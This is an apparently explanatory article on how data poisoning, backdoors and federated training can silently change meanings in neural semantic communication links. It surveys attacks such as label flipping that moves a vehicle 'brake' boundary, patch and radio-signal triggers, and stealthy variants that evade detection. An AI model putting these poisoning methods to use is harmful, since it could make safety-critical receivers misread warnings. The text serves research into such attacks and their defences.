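# Data poisoning and federated desynchronisation in learned communication systems

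## What is a learned communication system, and how can its meanings drift?

A learned communication system uses neural networks to do the work that engineers otherwise divide among compression formats, error-correcting codes and modulation schemes. A network at the sending end turns an image, a sentence or a sensor reading into a short list of numbers, and another at the receiving end turns those numbers back into an image or a sentence, or directly into a decision. Researchers call this semantic communication because the numbers carry what matters for a task rather than an exact copy of the data. For example, a car warning the car behind it can send just enough information to make that car brake, instead of sending its camera picture.

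Conventional communication systems use written standards to define what each signal means. In ASCII, for example, the byte 01000001 stands for the letter A, and an engineer can look this up. A learned system has no such table. Training determines what each list of numbers stands for, and later training at one or both ends of the link can change those meanings. The receiver may then decode a different message from the one sent, even if there were no transmission errors.

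### One message, from encoder to decoder

Two early systems set the pattern for much later work. Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz built DeepJSCC for images in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission* (2018), and Xie, Qin and colleagues built DeepSC for text in *Deep Learning Enabled Semantic Communication Systems* (2020).

In DeepJSCC an image first enters the semantic encoder, a convolutional network, which scans the picture with small learned filters. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values; at a compression ratio of one sixth, one of the settings in the experiments, the encoder reduces them to 512 complex numbers. These numbers are the latent representation. A final layer rescales them so that their average power equals a fixed budget. The transmitter then puts them on the air as they are, with no conversion into bits. The channel weakens them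 and adds noise, and the semantic decoder, a second convolutional network, produces an image from whatever arrives. With E for the encoder, D for the decoder, h for the fading of the radio signal and w for the noise, the whole system fits on one line:

x̂ = D(h · E(x) + w)

Training adjusts both networks together to minimise the average of d(x, x̂), the mean squared difference between the pixels of the original image x and those of the reconstruction x̂. During training, a simulated channel sits between the two networks as a layer without adjustable parameters, so that corrections computed at the decoder's output can pass back through it to the encoder.

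DeepSC splits each end in two. At the sender a semantic encoder, made of Transformer layers (the architecture behind large language models), extracts the content of the sentence, and a channel encoder turns that content into symbols for transmission. The receiver has a channel decoder and a semantic decoder that undo the two steps in reverse order. The training loss has two terms:

L_total = L_CE − λ · L_MI

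The cross-entropy L_CE is small when the decoder gives high probability to the words of the original sentence. L_MI estimates the mutual information between sent and received symbols, or how much one reveals about the other, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues trained and tested DeepSC on about two million sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. In simulations with plain noise, DeepSC recovered more than 90% of single words once the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) exceeded 6 decibels.

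Both losses compare the input with the output. Neither specifies where in the latent space the word "brake" or a picture of a dog belongs, so any arrangement works as long as the decoder fits it.

Many later designs also give the two ends a knowledge base, which is shared background information that lets the encoder leave things out and the decoder fill them in. *Secure Digital Semantic Communications* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a store of domain knowledge and context. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) counts trained models and data samples as the knowledge base, so the term can cover anything from a table of facts to a network's weights. If two cars hold the same map, "junction 4" is a sufficient message, but if the receiving car has a newer map with different numbers, the same message directs it to a different place. *A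 Survey on Semantic Communication Networks* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats consensus between the knowledge bases as a prerequisite for the link, and lists poisoning and desynchronisation of knowledge bases among the attacks on it.

### Why error checks miss a change of meaning

Engineers have good tools for checking whether a message arrived intact. The bit-error rate is the share of received bits that differ from those sent. A checksum is a short number that the sender computes from the bits and the receiver computes again. If the two numbers differ, the data was damaged. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the message, and authentication shows who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way.

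All of these tools operate after the encoder has finished. Chen and colleagues describe one common design for digital semantic communication, in which both ends hold a codebook, a numbered list of latent vectors, and the sender transmits only the number of the entry that best fits. Suppose entry 17 stands for "brake" in the sender's copy, but an update has changed it to "go" in the receiver's. When the sender transmits 17, the bit-error rate is zero, the checksum matches, the decryption works and the signature is genuine. These results are all correct, because the sender did send 17, but the receiver interprets it as "go".

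Analogue systems such as DeepJSCC never convert the latent representation to bits, so they have no bit-error rate to measure. Signal power doesn't reveal a change in meaning either, because the normalising layer fixes it whatever the encoder has learned. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) start their survey of the field, *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, from this gap. They say that encryption, authentication and error control remain necessary but are not sufficient to protect what the message means. Their insufficiency can be shown without an experiment, because a check that uses only the encoder's output and the received copy cannot depend on what the output stands for.

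Learned decoders also remove an accidental warning sign. A conventional digital image link works well down to a certain channel quality and then fails abruptly and obviously, which engineers call the cliff effect. Bourtsoulatze and colleagues found that DeepJSCC degrades gradually instead. They attribute this to the encoder placing similar images at nearby points, so that a slightly displaced point still decodes to something close to the original. This helps with noise, but it also means that the decoder returns a picture in conditions where a conventional system would have returned none.

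Xie and colleagues sent the sentence "it is an important step towards equal rights for all passengers" over a fading channel at 18 decibels. A conventional system with Huffman compression and turbo coding returned misspelt text ending in "atp passurerrs", while DeepSC returned the sentence correctly. An earlier neural system returned "it is an essential way towards our principles for democracy", which is fluent but has a different meaning. Channel noise caused this error, not an attacker or drift, and the sentence is a single example chosen for display. It does show that a decoder that has learned to write well can make errors that give the reader no reason to ask for a repeat.

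Scores for output quality are useful in the laboratory. BLEU counts how many of the original's words and word groups reappear in the reconstruction. Because it penalises replacing "car" with "automobile", Xie and colleagues added a sentence similarity score, which compares the two sentences as vectors from the language model BERT. Neither score is very sensitive to a single critical word. A ten-word order with one wrong word still scores 90% on single words, even if that word is the verb. Both scores also require the original sentence, which a receiver in service does not have.

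### Why separately trained networks disagree

Joint training produces a decoder that works with its own encoder. Because of a symmetry in the loss, that decoder is not guaranteed to work with any other encoder, even one with the same design and training data.

Take a channel that adds equally strong noise to every number, and let R be a rotation of the latent space. Replace the encoder E by one that applies R to its output, and let the decoder undo R before doing anything else. The receiver then computes

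D(R⁻¹(R · E(x) + w)) = D(E(x) + R⁻¹w)

Rotating noise of this kind does not change its statistics, so the average loss stays exactly the same. The transmitted power is also unchanged. The same is true for reflections and for permutations, which only change the order of the numbers. For example, if two filters in the encoder's last layer are swapped, along with the matching inputs of the decoder's first layer, every reconstruction stays the same except for differences due to the random noise. Sixteen filters can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. Training does not favour any one ordering, so the outcome depends on the random initial weights and the order of the training examples.

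Trained networks behave roughly as this argument predicts. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained a small autoencoder (an encoder and decoder that learn to reproduce their input) several times from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The latent representation had only two numbers, so they could plot it. The clouds of points had nearly the same shape each time but different orientations. Their method assumes that retraining preserves the angles between points and changes little else. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) keeps that assumption and lists the possible changes as rotations, reflections and rescalings. The assumption describes an empirical regularity, and two networks with different architectures or data may differ by more than a rotation.

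Moschella and colleagues then joined the encoder from one training run to the decoder from another. The reconstruction error rose from 0.66 to 97.79 on MNIST, and from 1.94 to 86.74 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They repeated the swap with variational autoencoders, which are trained so that almost every point in the latent space decodes to something plausible. The error was about as large (98.51 on MNIST, against 1.31 for matched pairs), but the outputs, though wrong, still made sense as images.

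In *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2025), Pannacci, Fiorellino and colleagues trained two DeepJSCC systems on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds, 42 for the sender's system and 43 for the receiver's. When the receiver decoded the sender's signal directly, it recovered no meaningful images. They were considering links whose two ends are sold by different manufacturers that refuse to share training data or model designs. *Soft Partitioning of Latent Space for Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024) also predicts a mismatch between separately trained ends, even when architecture, data and objective are the same, and *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024) draws the same conclusion for encoders that share a task.

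This difference matters for safety because someone looking at the mismatched DeepJSCC pair's output would know at once that something had broken, but might notice nothing wrong with the variational autoencoder's output. For a failure to go unnoticed in this way, the decoder must be able to produce only plausible outputs, as with a generative model or a classifier that has to choose one of a few commands.

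### A rotation of 50 degrees

A minimal example of quiet drift has two words, each sent as a pair of numbers. The encoder sends "brake" as the point (1, 0) and "go" as (0, 1), and the decoder picks the word whose point is nearer to what it receives. Suppose an update then rotates the encoder's output by 50 degrees but leaves the decoder unchanged.

"Brake" moves to (cos 50°, sin 50°), or about (0.64, 0.77). It is now 0.85 from the decoder's point for "brake" and 0.68 from the point for "go", so the decoder decodes it as "go". "Go" moves to (−0.77, 0.64), which is 0.85 from the point for "go" and 1.88 from the point for "brake", so the decoder still decodes it as "go". Both vectors keep length 1, so signal power is unchanged.

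The border between the two meanings is the diagonal line halfway between the reference points. Rotation of up to 45 degrees causes no errors on a clean channel, but as it brings "brake" closer to the border, noise pushes the signal across more often. When the gradual rotation goes just past 45 degrees, every "brake" on a clean channel suddenly becomes "go".

The damage also affects only one word, so the drop in accuracy depends on how often that word is sent. If half of the messages are "brake", accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, which any test would reveal. But accuracy drops only to 99% if one message in a hundred is "brake", even though the link has lost every warning it was built to carry.

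### Measuring disagreement, and telling two failures apart

Researchers compare two systems, A and B, in three main ways. The most direct is to pair A's encoder with B's decoder and count how often the result is right. Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2023), in *Semantic Channel Equalizer*, did this with coloured images of digits, each compressed to two complex numbers. One sender and receiver had learned to name the digit, and another pair had learned to tell odd from even. On an error-free channel, the digit pair scored 78.4% and the odd-or-even pair 94.4%. When the digit sender transmitted to the odd-or-even receiver, accuracy was 40.4%, below the 50% that random symbols would yield.

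The signal contained the information, since a receiver that used the digit decoder first and then worked out the parity would have scored 88%. The odd-or-even receiver misread the signal systematically, as the decoder in the 50-degree example does. But the two pairs differed in their tasks as well as their training runs, so we can infer little from the figure about how much random seeds alone contribute.

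Sana and Calvanese Strinati also explain what such a score can measure. Each system divides the latent space into regions and assigns a meaning to each. For a given meaning, the score can measure the fraction of the sender's region that lies inside the receiver's region for the same meaning. In the 50-degree example, that fraction falls from 1 to 0 for "brake" and stays at 1 for "go". Reporting the fraction separately for each meaning reveals failures that an average, such as the 99% one, can hide.

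A second measure uses anchors, which are reference inputs that both ends can encode. It is the average distance between A's point and B's point for the same anchor. This measure needs no correct answers, but both latent spaces must have the same number of dimensions, and the distance has no natural threshold. A rotation of 40 degrees gives a distance of 0.68 and causes no misreading on a clean channel, while a rotation of 50 degrees gives 0.85 and causes "brake" to be misread.

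The third measure compares the two latent spaces by their internal shape. Moschella and colleagues describe each input by its cosine similarity to every anchor in the same space, which depends only on angles, and then compare these descriptions across systems. They tested this on about 20,000 English words in two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, with 300 anchors. The two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 when compared directly and 0.86 when compared through the anchors.

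A high value on this last measure shows that the two spaces have the same structure and that a rotation could bring them back together, but not that the two ends currently understand each other. Rotations preserve angles, so in the 50-degree example the similarity between the old encoder and the new one is a perfect 1 even though every "brake" comes out as "go".

None of the three measures alone can distinguish between the two failures that matter here. In the first, the two ends stop agreeing, so the receiver decodes messages differently from how the sender's own decoder would. In the second, both ends have learned the same wrong meaning. Suppose an attacker relabels the whole system's training data so that scenes with a stopped car ahead count as "go". The encoder then sends (0, 1) for such a scene, the decoder decodes it as "go", and the two ends agree perfectly. The table compares both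 cases with a harmless one, in which the encoder and decoder rotate together.

| What has changed | Sent when the car should brake | Receiver reads | Distance between the ends' points | Similarity by angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | brake | 0 | 1 |
| Encoder alone rotates by 50° | (0.64, 0.77) | go | 0.85 | 1 |
| Encoder and decoder both rotate by 50° | (0.64, 0.77) | brake | 0 | 1 |
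| Both ends learn that this scene means "go" | (0, 1) | go | 0 | 1 |

When the sender and receiver have both learned the same wrong meaning, every comparison between them gives the same result as in a system working correctly. Only testing them on scenes whose correct answers are known independently exposes the error. Copying one model to both ends fixes a disagreement but not a shared error, and if the copied model is poisoned, it spreads the wrong meaning.

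### How the mapping comes to change

Three kinds of training can change a semantic mapping after it is first set. One is federated learning, in which participants train a shared model while keeping their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on local examples, and the server combines the results, usually by federated averaging (FedAvg), which takes a weighted average of the participants' parameters. In the life cycle that Meng and colleagues describe in their survey, edge servers (computers close to the users) do this training, and small devices such as sensors, which cannot retrain a model, download trained models from them. The survey states that the receiver's decoding model must stay synchronised with the sender's encoding model. A device that misses an update loses this synchronisation, and averaging over participants with different data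 may weaken it even when every download succeeds.

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wishes. According to Meng and colleagues, the most common form is label flipping, which assigns training examples to the wrong category. Clean-label poisoning is harder to detect because it alters the inputs and leaves every label correct. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when an input or signal carries a chosen trigger, so ordinary tests come out normal. In federated learning, an attacker can also send harmful model updates directly, which is called model poisoning. Joint training on poisoned data tends to make the two ends agree on the wrong thing, while poison in one end's updates can make them disagree.

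Continual learning, which is training that continues after deployment, has a legitimate purpose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Adaptive Semantic Codec Update Strategy for Dynamic Semantic Communications*, point out that an encoder and decoder trained only once become stale as weather, tasks and user behaviour change. They measure the change by passing old and new images through a fixed encoder and combining four distances between the resulting features. A curve fitted to this drift score accounted for about half of the variation in lost image quality on test data (R² of 0.51), which is enough to show a trend but too little to predict individual cases. The score measures drift in the data, while the mapping changes only when someone updates the networks in response. Wang and colleagues also model how long an update waits and how long it takes to process. If an update reaches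 the encoder before the decoder, the old decoder receives messages from the new encoder until it is updated too.

Zhang and colleagues combine these routes in a February 2026 survey, where they list dependence on training data as one of three security concerns that come with learned communication. Under it they name two attacks, data poisoning and "federated desynchronization", and say that these move semantic boundaries during deployment and silently alter meaning. A semantic boundary is the border between one reading and another, such as the diagonal line in the 50-degree example. In their illustration, an attacker poisons the data used to train or update an encoder and decoder, which gradually shifts the mapping while the channel still delivers every bit correctly.

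The illustration is coherent, and the 50-degree example shows that the geometry permits it, but neither is a measurement. The claim also combines several independent assertions, all of which would have to be true. Poisoned data would have to move the boundary in a communication system, not just in an image classifier. Federated training would have to separate endpoints that began in agreement, with or without an attacker. The movement would have to build up in service, where updates could correct it as well as cause it. To justify "silently", the movement would also have to escape tests designed to detect changed meanings, since bit-error rates and checksums could never detect them.

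## How does poisoned training data change what a message means?

An encoder and decoder that train together minimise a single loss, and poisoned examples enter that loss exactly as honest ones do. If a share p of the training data is poisoned, the two networks minimise

L = (1 − p) · L_clean + p · L_poison

L_clean is the average loss on honest examples. L_poison is the average loss on altered examples, measured against the attacker's answers. Training gives up some performance on honest examples wherever it gains more on the altered ones.

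### How a false label moves a boundary

The two-word code from the 50-degree example is small enough to follow one correction by hand. "Brake" is the point (1, 0) and "go" is (0, 1). The decoder now scores a point z by the product w · z, with w = (−1, 1), and the logistic function σ turns the score into a probability of "go". For "brake" the score is −1 and the probability of "go" is 27%. Suppose one training example shows a stopped car ahead but carries the label "go". Training then changes both factors of the product:

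w → w + η(1 − σ(w · z)) z

z → z + η(1 − σ(w · z)) w

With a step size η of 0.5, one training step on the false label changes the decoder's w to (−0.63, 1) and makes the encoder move the scene to (0.63, 0.37). The decoder's change alone would raise the probability of "go" to 35%, and the encoder's alone would raise it to 43%. Together they raise it to 49%, and the next step takes the scene across the border into "go".

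A real encoder uses the same weights for every picture, so moving one scene also moves similar ones. Honest examples of "brake" pull those scenes back, so the outcome depends on the proportion of poisoned to honest examples. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the decoder's probabilities match the share of each label among similar scenes. If an attacker relabels a random fraction f of the "brake" examples as "go", a scene that would get a "brake" probability of q from honest data gets q(1 − f) instead. The border between "brake" and "go" therefore moves from q = 1/2 to q = 1/(2(1 − f)).

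Suppose the probability that a car needs to brake is a logistic function of the distance to the car ahead, equal to 50% at 30 metres and with a scale of 5 metres. Relabelling 20% of the "brake" examples as "go" moves the border between the two messages from 30 to 27.4 metres, and relabelling 40% moves it to 22 metres. At 50% the border disappears and the car never brakes. An attacker who targets a narrow range of distances needs to relabel far fewer examples. Relabelling a third of the "brake" scenes between 25 and 30 metres is enough to turn that whole band into "go", without changing the message at any other distance.

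### What each kind of poisoning requires

Guo and colleagues point out that false labels are easier to detect than clean-label poisoning because they contradict the data. An accuracy test will also catch false labels, but only if the test labels come from a different source than the training labels. Teams often train and test on parts of the same dataset. If false labels are spread throughout it, the test will score "go" as correct for a stopped car.

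Clean-label poisoning starts from a correctly labelled example, such as a clear road labelled "go". The attacker changes the picture slightly so that the encoder gives it nearly the same encoding as one particular "brake" scene, although a person still sees a clear road. Training on this picture teaches the networks to treat nearby encodings as "go", including that of the "brake" scene. Alternatively, the attacker adds a small mark only to pictures of clear roads. Every label stays correct, but the networks can learn that the mark means "go".

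An attacker usually needs access twice to use a backdoor, once during training to plant it and again in service to present the trigger. The trigger can be something other than a mark added to the picture. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) ties the backdoor to the wireless channel instead of the input. *CSBA* (2024), an attack on connected vehicles, uses content already in the scene, which then vanishes from the received picture while the rest stays unchanged. Because the trigger already appears on the road, the attacker does not need access again after training.

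| Kind of poisoning | What the attacker must control | Accuracy on independently labelled, trigger-free inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled data | Labels of some training examples | Falls in proportion to how often the altered meanings occur |
| Clean-label | Contents of some training inputs, and usually some knowledge of the encoder | Close to normal, apart from the scenes the attacker aimed at |
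| Backdoor with a marked input | Training inputs and their targets, and later the sender's input | Close to normal |
| Backdoor with a radio trigger | Signals and labels in the receiver's training, and later a transmitter within range | Close to normal |

### Backdoors that replace the picture

Research on backdoors in semantic communication began in 2023 with an attack that Yang, Lai and colleagues call SC Trojan in *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (2026). It adds a patch to some training images and pairs them with a false class, so the receiver learns to respond to the patch and ignore the rest of the picture. The attack worked better with more poisoned data and over cleaner channels, and had little effect on images without the patch.

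Yang and colleagues later adapted SC Trojan to links that return a whole picture, and poisoned 20% of the training data. Over a channel at 25 decibels, the attack succeeded in 85% to 93% of attempts, depending on the system and dataset. It also lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of ordinary pictures by 2.7 to 5.9 decibels. PSNR measures picture quality by comparing the largest possible pixel value with the typical error. At 20 decibels the typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range, and at 30 decibels it is about 3%.

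Zhou, Hu and Qian (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Semantic-Symbol Reconstruction in Semantic Communications*, planted a backdoor that makes the receiver output a chosen image rather than a chosen class. The attacker can alter both the sender's collection of images to transmit and the receiver's collection of images to reproduce. A white square in the corner of an MNIST digit, or a coloured square on a CIFAR-10 photograph, makes the receiver produce a handwritten 5. They trained separate models with between 1% and 40% of the data poisoned and tested them at SNRs from 1 to 13 decibels.

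Their results are PSNR values, not attack success rates, so they measure how closely the output for a marked image matches the planted 5. At a compression ratio of one eighth, poisoning 1% of MNIST gave a PSNR of 29.5 decibels. Poisoning the same share of CIFAR-10 gave only 13.8 decibels, a typical error of a fifth of the brightness range, so the model had not properly learned the backdoor. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 raised the PSNR to 30.0 decibels.

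As the poisoned share of the training data grew from 1% to 40%, quality on unmarked images fell from 28.3 to 25.7 decibels on MNIST and from 25.9 to 23.3 decibels on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model having fewer unpoisoned examples to learn from. A loss of that size is measurable only by someone who has an unpoisoned model to compare with.

Zhou and colleagues also designed defences, one of which keeps both collections of training data with the sender. The receiver's network passes its intermediate results back so that the sender can compute the loss. An attacker who can reach only the receiver's data then has nothing to alter. They argue for this design but did not measure how well it works, and it would not stop an attacker who has access to the sender.

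An optimiser can also search for the trigger. Any two images that carry it should produce nearly the same latent representation, because both have to decode to the digit 5. The optimiser looks for the smallest mark with this effect, and on MNIST the mark it found activated the backdoor.

The defence with the fullest measurements prunes the encoder by removing filters that respond weakly to most training images. Zhou and colleagues reason that a backdoor filter responds strongly to the trigger and weakly to everything else, which holds as long as poisoned images are a minority. They stop pruning when the representations of suspect images no longer change sharply. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction of marked images recovered to 99.98%, while performance on clean images fell by about 2%. On MNIST, the loss on clean images was similar, but the reconstruction of marked images recovered to only 67.8%.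 They count both backdoors as eliminated, though on MNIST the receiver still did not fully recover the original digit.

A planted picture also leaves a trace in the data because it has to occur many times, so a defender can look for near-identical targets at the receiver and delete them. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks on Semantic Symbols in Semantic Communications*, a follow-up paper by Zhou, Hu and Qian, showed how an attacker could evade this check. They added noise to each copy of the 5 until some unpoisoned images were closer together than the planted ones. They also replaced the visible square with a faint pattern that changed no pixel by more than 2% of its range on MNIST, or 4% on CIFAR-10. With noisy targets, they report that the attack worked on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, the share at which their earlier backdoor had failed. The smallest share that works evidently depends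 on details of the set-up, so these experiments don't establish a level below which poisoning is harmless.

### One trigger, four false pictures

Each of these backdoors has a single planted output. Yang and colleagues built one with four, where the strength of the trigger determines which output appears. A separate network computes a faint pattern for each image. The poisoned data contains the image with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of that pattern, and pairs each version with a different false picture. The loss trains the system to produce the assigned false picture at each strength and to reproduce images without the pattern faithfully. Further loss terms keep the pattern hard to see and push the latent representations of images with and without it apart.

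The tests covered five image-transmission systems, including DeepJSCC, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a five-category subset of ImageNet. With 20% of the training data poisoned and a channel signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels, the attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time for every combination of system and dataset, and unmarked images lost between 0.5 and 2.2 decibels of quality. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, the attack succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts.

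Poisoning harmed ordinary use even less when Yang and colleagues attached a classifier to the receiver. On clean MNIST digits at 5 decibels, accuracy fell from 93.28% to 93.02% for DeepJSCC, and by at most 0.71 percentage points for any of the five systems. The share of poisoned data had a much larger effect on the attack's success. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded only about 50% of the time at 25 decibels and about 30% of the time at 5 decibels.

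The exact success rates are somewhat uncertain. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the output's resemblance to a planted picture exceeds a threshold, which they define as three standard deviations below the average resemblance for ordinary outputs. Nearly every ordinary output would pass this test, yet they report a success rate of zero for clean systems, so they presumably used a different threshold. Their formula also counts a resemblance to any of the four planted pictures as a success, even if it isn't the intended one.

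Their defence adds random noise to each input and averages the outputs:

S(x) = average of f(x + ε)

Here f is the whole link and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the pixel range. The noise hides the faint pattern. Attack success fell below 1% in every test, and image quality fell by less than 0.5 decibels. Noise this strong would alone reduce a picture to about 12 decibels, so the small loss depends on averaging over repeated passes or on the link filtering the noise out. Each extra transmission uses bandwidth that semantic communication is meant to save.

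Yang and colleagues also prove a guarantee, which is much narrower than the measured effect. With their noise level, no output pixel can change by more than about 3.2 times the length of the trigger, taken as a vector of pixel changes. Because no pixel can change by more than 1 anyway, the bound is informative only for triggers shorter than 0.31. A trigger of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about one and a half steps out of 255. The measured success rates do not cover an attacker who expects the noise and includes it when training the backdoor.

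### A trigger in the radio signal

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, the team behind SC Trojan, moved the trigger out of the picture altogether. In their system two senders transmit at once and the receiver gets the sum of their signals. For each sender the receiver has one network that rebuilds the image and another that names its class. The attacker adds a fixed, weak waveform to the sum:

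y = h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + n + h_t x_t

The terms x₁ and x₂ are the two senders' signals, x_t is the trigger, each h is the fading on one path, and n is noise. In a poisoned training update, the attacker replaces the correct label for the second sender's image with one of their choosing. The first sender's label and both images are unchanged.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 at 20 decibels, with 100 complex numbers per image. The poisoning rate is the chance that a training update is poisoned, so it can't be compared with a share of altered images. Sagduyu and colleagues found high attack success for the second sender over a broad range of trigger strengths and poisoning rates. For the first sender, attack success stayed near 10%, which is the chance level with ten classes. Averaged over all settings, classification accuracy fell by 0.07% and image quality by 0.12 decibels compared with an unattacked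 system.

The receiver therefore rebuilds the right picture but assigns it the wrong class. A second classifier given only the rebuilt picture might detect the error, but it could not do so in the attacks by Zhou's and Yang's teams, where the picture itself is false.

The attack's success dropped to near chance if the trigger began at a different moment in service than in training. Training with random offsets largely solved this for the attacker. With a trigger at a tenth of the signal's power and one update in ten poisoned, a window of ten transmitted symbols kept 91.5% of the success that exact timing would have given. Access is a bigger obstacle than timing, because a transmitter near the receiver can supply the waveform, but the attacker must also get false labels into the receiver's training.

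The team's defence, trigger-aware training, adds other random waveforms to the received signal and keeps the correct labels. These examples counteract the poisoned ones, much as correctly labelled "brake" scenes counteract relabelled ones. The defence reduced attack success to near chance. Accuracy was 0.32% higher and image quality 1.01 decibels higher than in the unattacked system, perhaps because training on disturbed signals makes the decoder more robust. An unattacked system trained on the same disturbed signals would be a fairer baseline. The defender also has to anticipate the form of the attack. Here, the same kind of random process generated the defender's and the attacker's waveforms, though the waveforms themselves differed.

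### Why both ends can agree on a planted meaning

Suppose a sender A and a receiver B each hold a copy of the same poisoned encoder E and decoder D. Before transmitting, A checks every message by decoding it with its own copy. For a picture x with a trigger t on it, and leaving noise aside, the check compares

D_A(E_A(x + t)) with D_B(E_A(x + t))

The two decoders are the same function, so the comparison passes for every input, marked or not. In Zhou and colleagues' attack, both sides of the comparison are a handwritten 5. Comparing anchors would reveal nothing either, as in the earlier case where both ends learned that a stopped car means "go". The three teams did not run this kind of test, but the result follows from how they built their systems.

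Joint training is also the usual way to get both ends to agree. Yang and colleagues describe it as the step that gives both ends a shared knowledge base and a consistent understanding, and they plant their backdoor in that shared knowledge.

The radio trigger is a partial exception. The attacker adds it to the signal after encoding, so the sender's copy of the decoder never receives it. The sender's check therefore returns the true class while the receiver returns the planted one, and comparing the two would expose the attack. This works only while the attacker is transmitting, so a scheduled test that uses anchors without the trigger would miss the attack.

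Comparing images within one model's latent space is a more promising way to detect poisoning than comparing the transmitter with the receiver. Yang and colleagues designed their loss to separate marked from unmarked images in that space, and Zhou and colleagues' marked images cluster together there. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (2025) uses such deviations from clean data to flag poisoned samples.

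### Does the meaning move gradually?

In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues describe, poisoned data gradually shifts the semantic mapping while the system is in use. In the backdoor experiments, researchers instead tested models after training. Zhou and colleagues trained each model for 120 epochs (passes through the data), Sagduyu and colleagues trained theirs for 100, and Yang and colleagues also poisoned a training run before testing the result. When they varied the amount of poisoned data, they trained a separate model for each amount rather than tracking one model over time.

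In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an attack worked half the time with 5% of the data poisoned and almost always with 20%. An attacker who added a little poisoned data at every update might therefore eventually reach the higher success rate. But clean data in the same updates might instead remove the backdoor, and a single training run cannot show which happens.

The backdoor results also differ from Zhang and colleagues' scenario in a more basic way. A good backdoor leaves unmarked messages alone, and the small losses on clean inputs are evidence that it did, which counts against a general movement of semantic boundaries. The attack added a second mapping for marked inputs and hardly changed the ordinary one. The gradual shift in Zhang and colleagues' scenario is closer to the relabelled braking distances, where the boundary itself moves and no trigger is needed.

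None of the four attacks uses clean labels either. SC Trojan and the radio trigger rely on a false class, and the other two rely on false pictures. The faint pattern in Zhou and colleagues' follow-up paper comes closest to clean-label poisoning. It resembles that method by bringing the latent representation of a marked image close to that of the planted one, but Zhou and colleagues also replaced the picture that the receiver should reproduce.

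In their work, a pattern computed on a clean model did not fit the poisoned one, because learning to output a new picture changes a network much more than pushing a class score over a decision boundary. They had to alternate between adjusting the pattern and retraining the model. A clean-label attacker who targets a point in the latent space would probably have the same problem if joint training changes the encoder, and an attacker who can only contribute data cannot keep retraining the victim's system to correct for this.

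A clean label is also hard to define in a link that returns pictures, because the correct output is the original image. If an attacker alters the encoder's input and leaves the correct image as the target, the networks learn to undo the alteration, which is the aim of trigger-aware training. Clean-label poisoning is a more natural threat to links whose decoder outputs a class or a command, such as "brake".

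Attackers can also target systems with many users. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Based Data Poisoning Attacks Defense* (2024) studies client devices that jointly train one decoder without sharing their data, when some of the devices train on poisoned samples. The attack uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that lowers accuracy most while avoiding detection, and the defence trains a detector on samples generated under that policy. In simulations on three image datasets, the detector outperformed five existing methods on accuracy. The attack aims to lower overall accuracy, a drop that an independently labelled test would reveal. The abstract does not specify whether the poisoned samples keep their correct labels.

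## How can federated training move honest endpoints apart?

Federated training can change what a message means even when every participant is honest and every label is correct. Differences between the participants' data are enough to cause this. For example, a car in city traffic and a car on an empty motorway record different scenes, and each trains its copy of the shared network on its own recordings. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning that its distribution differs between participants. A random, even split of one dataset is IID.

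### One round of federated averaging

Let θ_g be the parameters of the model that the server sends out at the start of a round. Each participant m trains its copy by repeating the following step many times:

θ_m → θ_m − η∇L_m(θ_m)

L_m is the average loss on that participant's data, ∇L_m is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The server then combines the results by federated averaging:

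new θ_g = Σ_m (D_m / D) · θ_m

D_m is the number of examples that participant m holds, and D is the total for all participants. *Cross-Domain Federated Semantic Communication with Global Representation Alignment and Domain-Aware Aggregation* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to an image link, where θ contains the parameters of both the encoder and the decoder. The server adds the parameters position by position, so it always adds the first weight of A's first filter to the first weight of B's first filter, even if the two filters have learned to detect different things.

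### How correct labels can move a meaning

The two-word code from the false-label example also shows how local training can change a code. "Brake" again starts as (1, 0), "go" as (0, 1) and the decoder's w as (−1, 1). Suppose the encoder also adds an adjustable shift b, initially zero, to every point it sends.

Car A drives on an empty motorway, so all its examples show a clear road with the correct label "go". Each training step changes w by the same rule as before. If z is the point for a clear road, the step also changes the shift:

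b → b + η(1 − σ(w · z)) w

Both changes make "go" more certain. But the shift also moves "brake", and A's data contains no examples of "brake" to counteract this. After five steps with η = 0.5, A's encoder sends "brake" as (0.59, 0.47), and A's decoder gives that point a 51% probability of "go". The car now misreads its own warning, even though its training data contained no errors.

Car B sits in a traffic jam and trains for five steps on "brake" alone, so it shifts in the opposite direction from car A. Its encoder sends "brake" as (1.47, −0.41), which is 1.24 away from A's point for the same scene.

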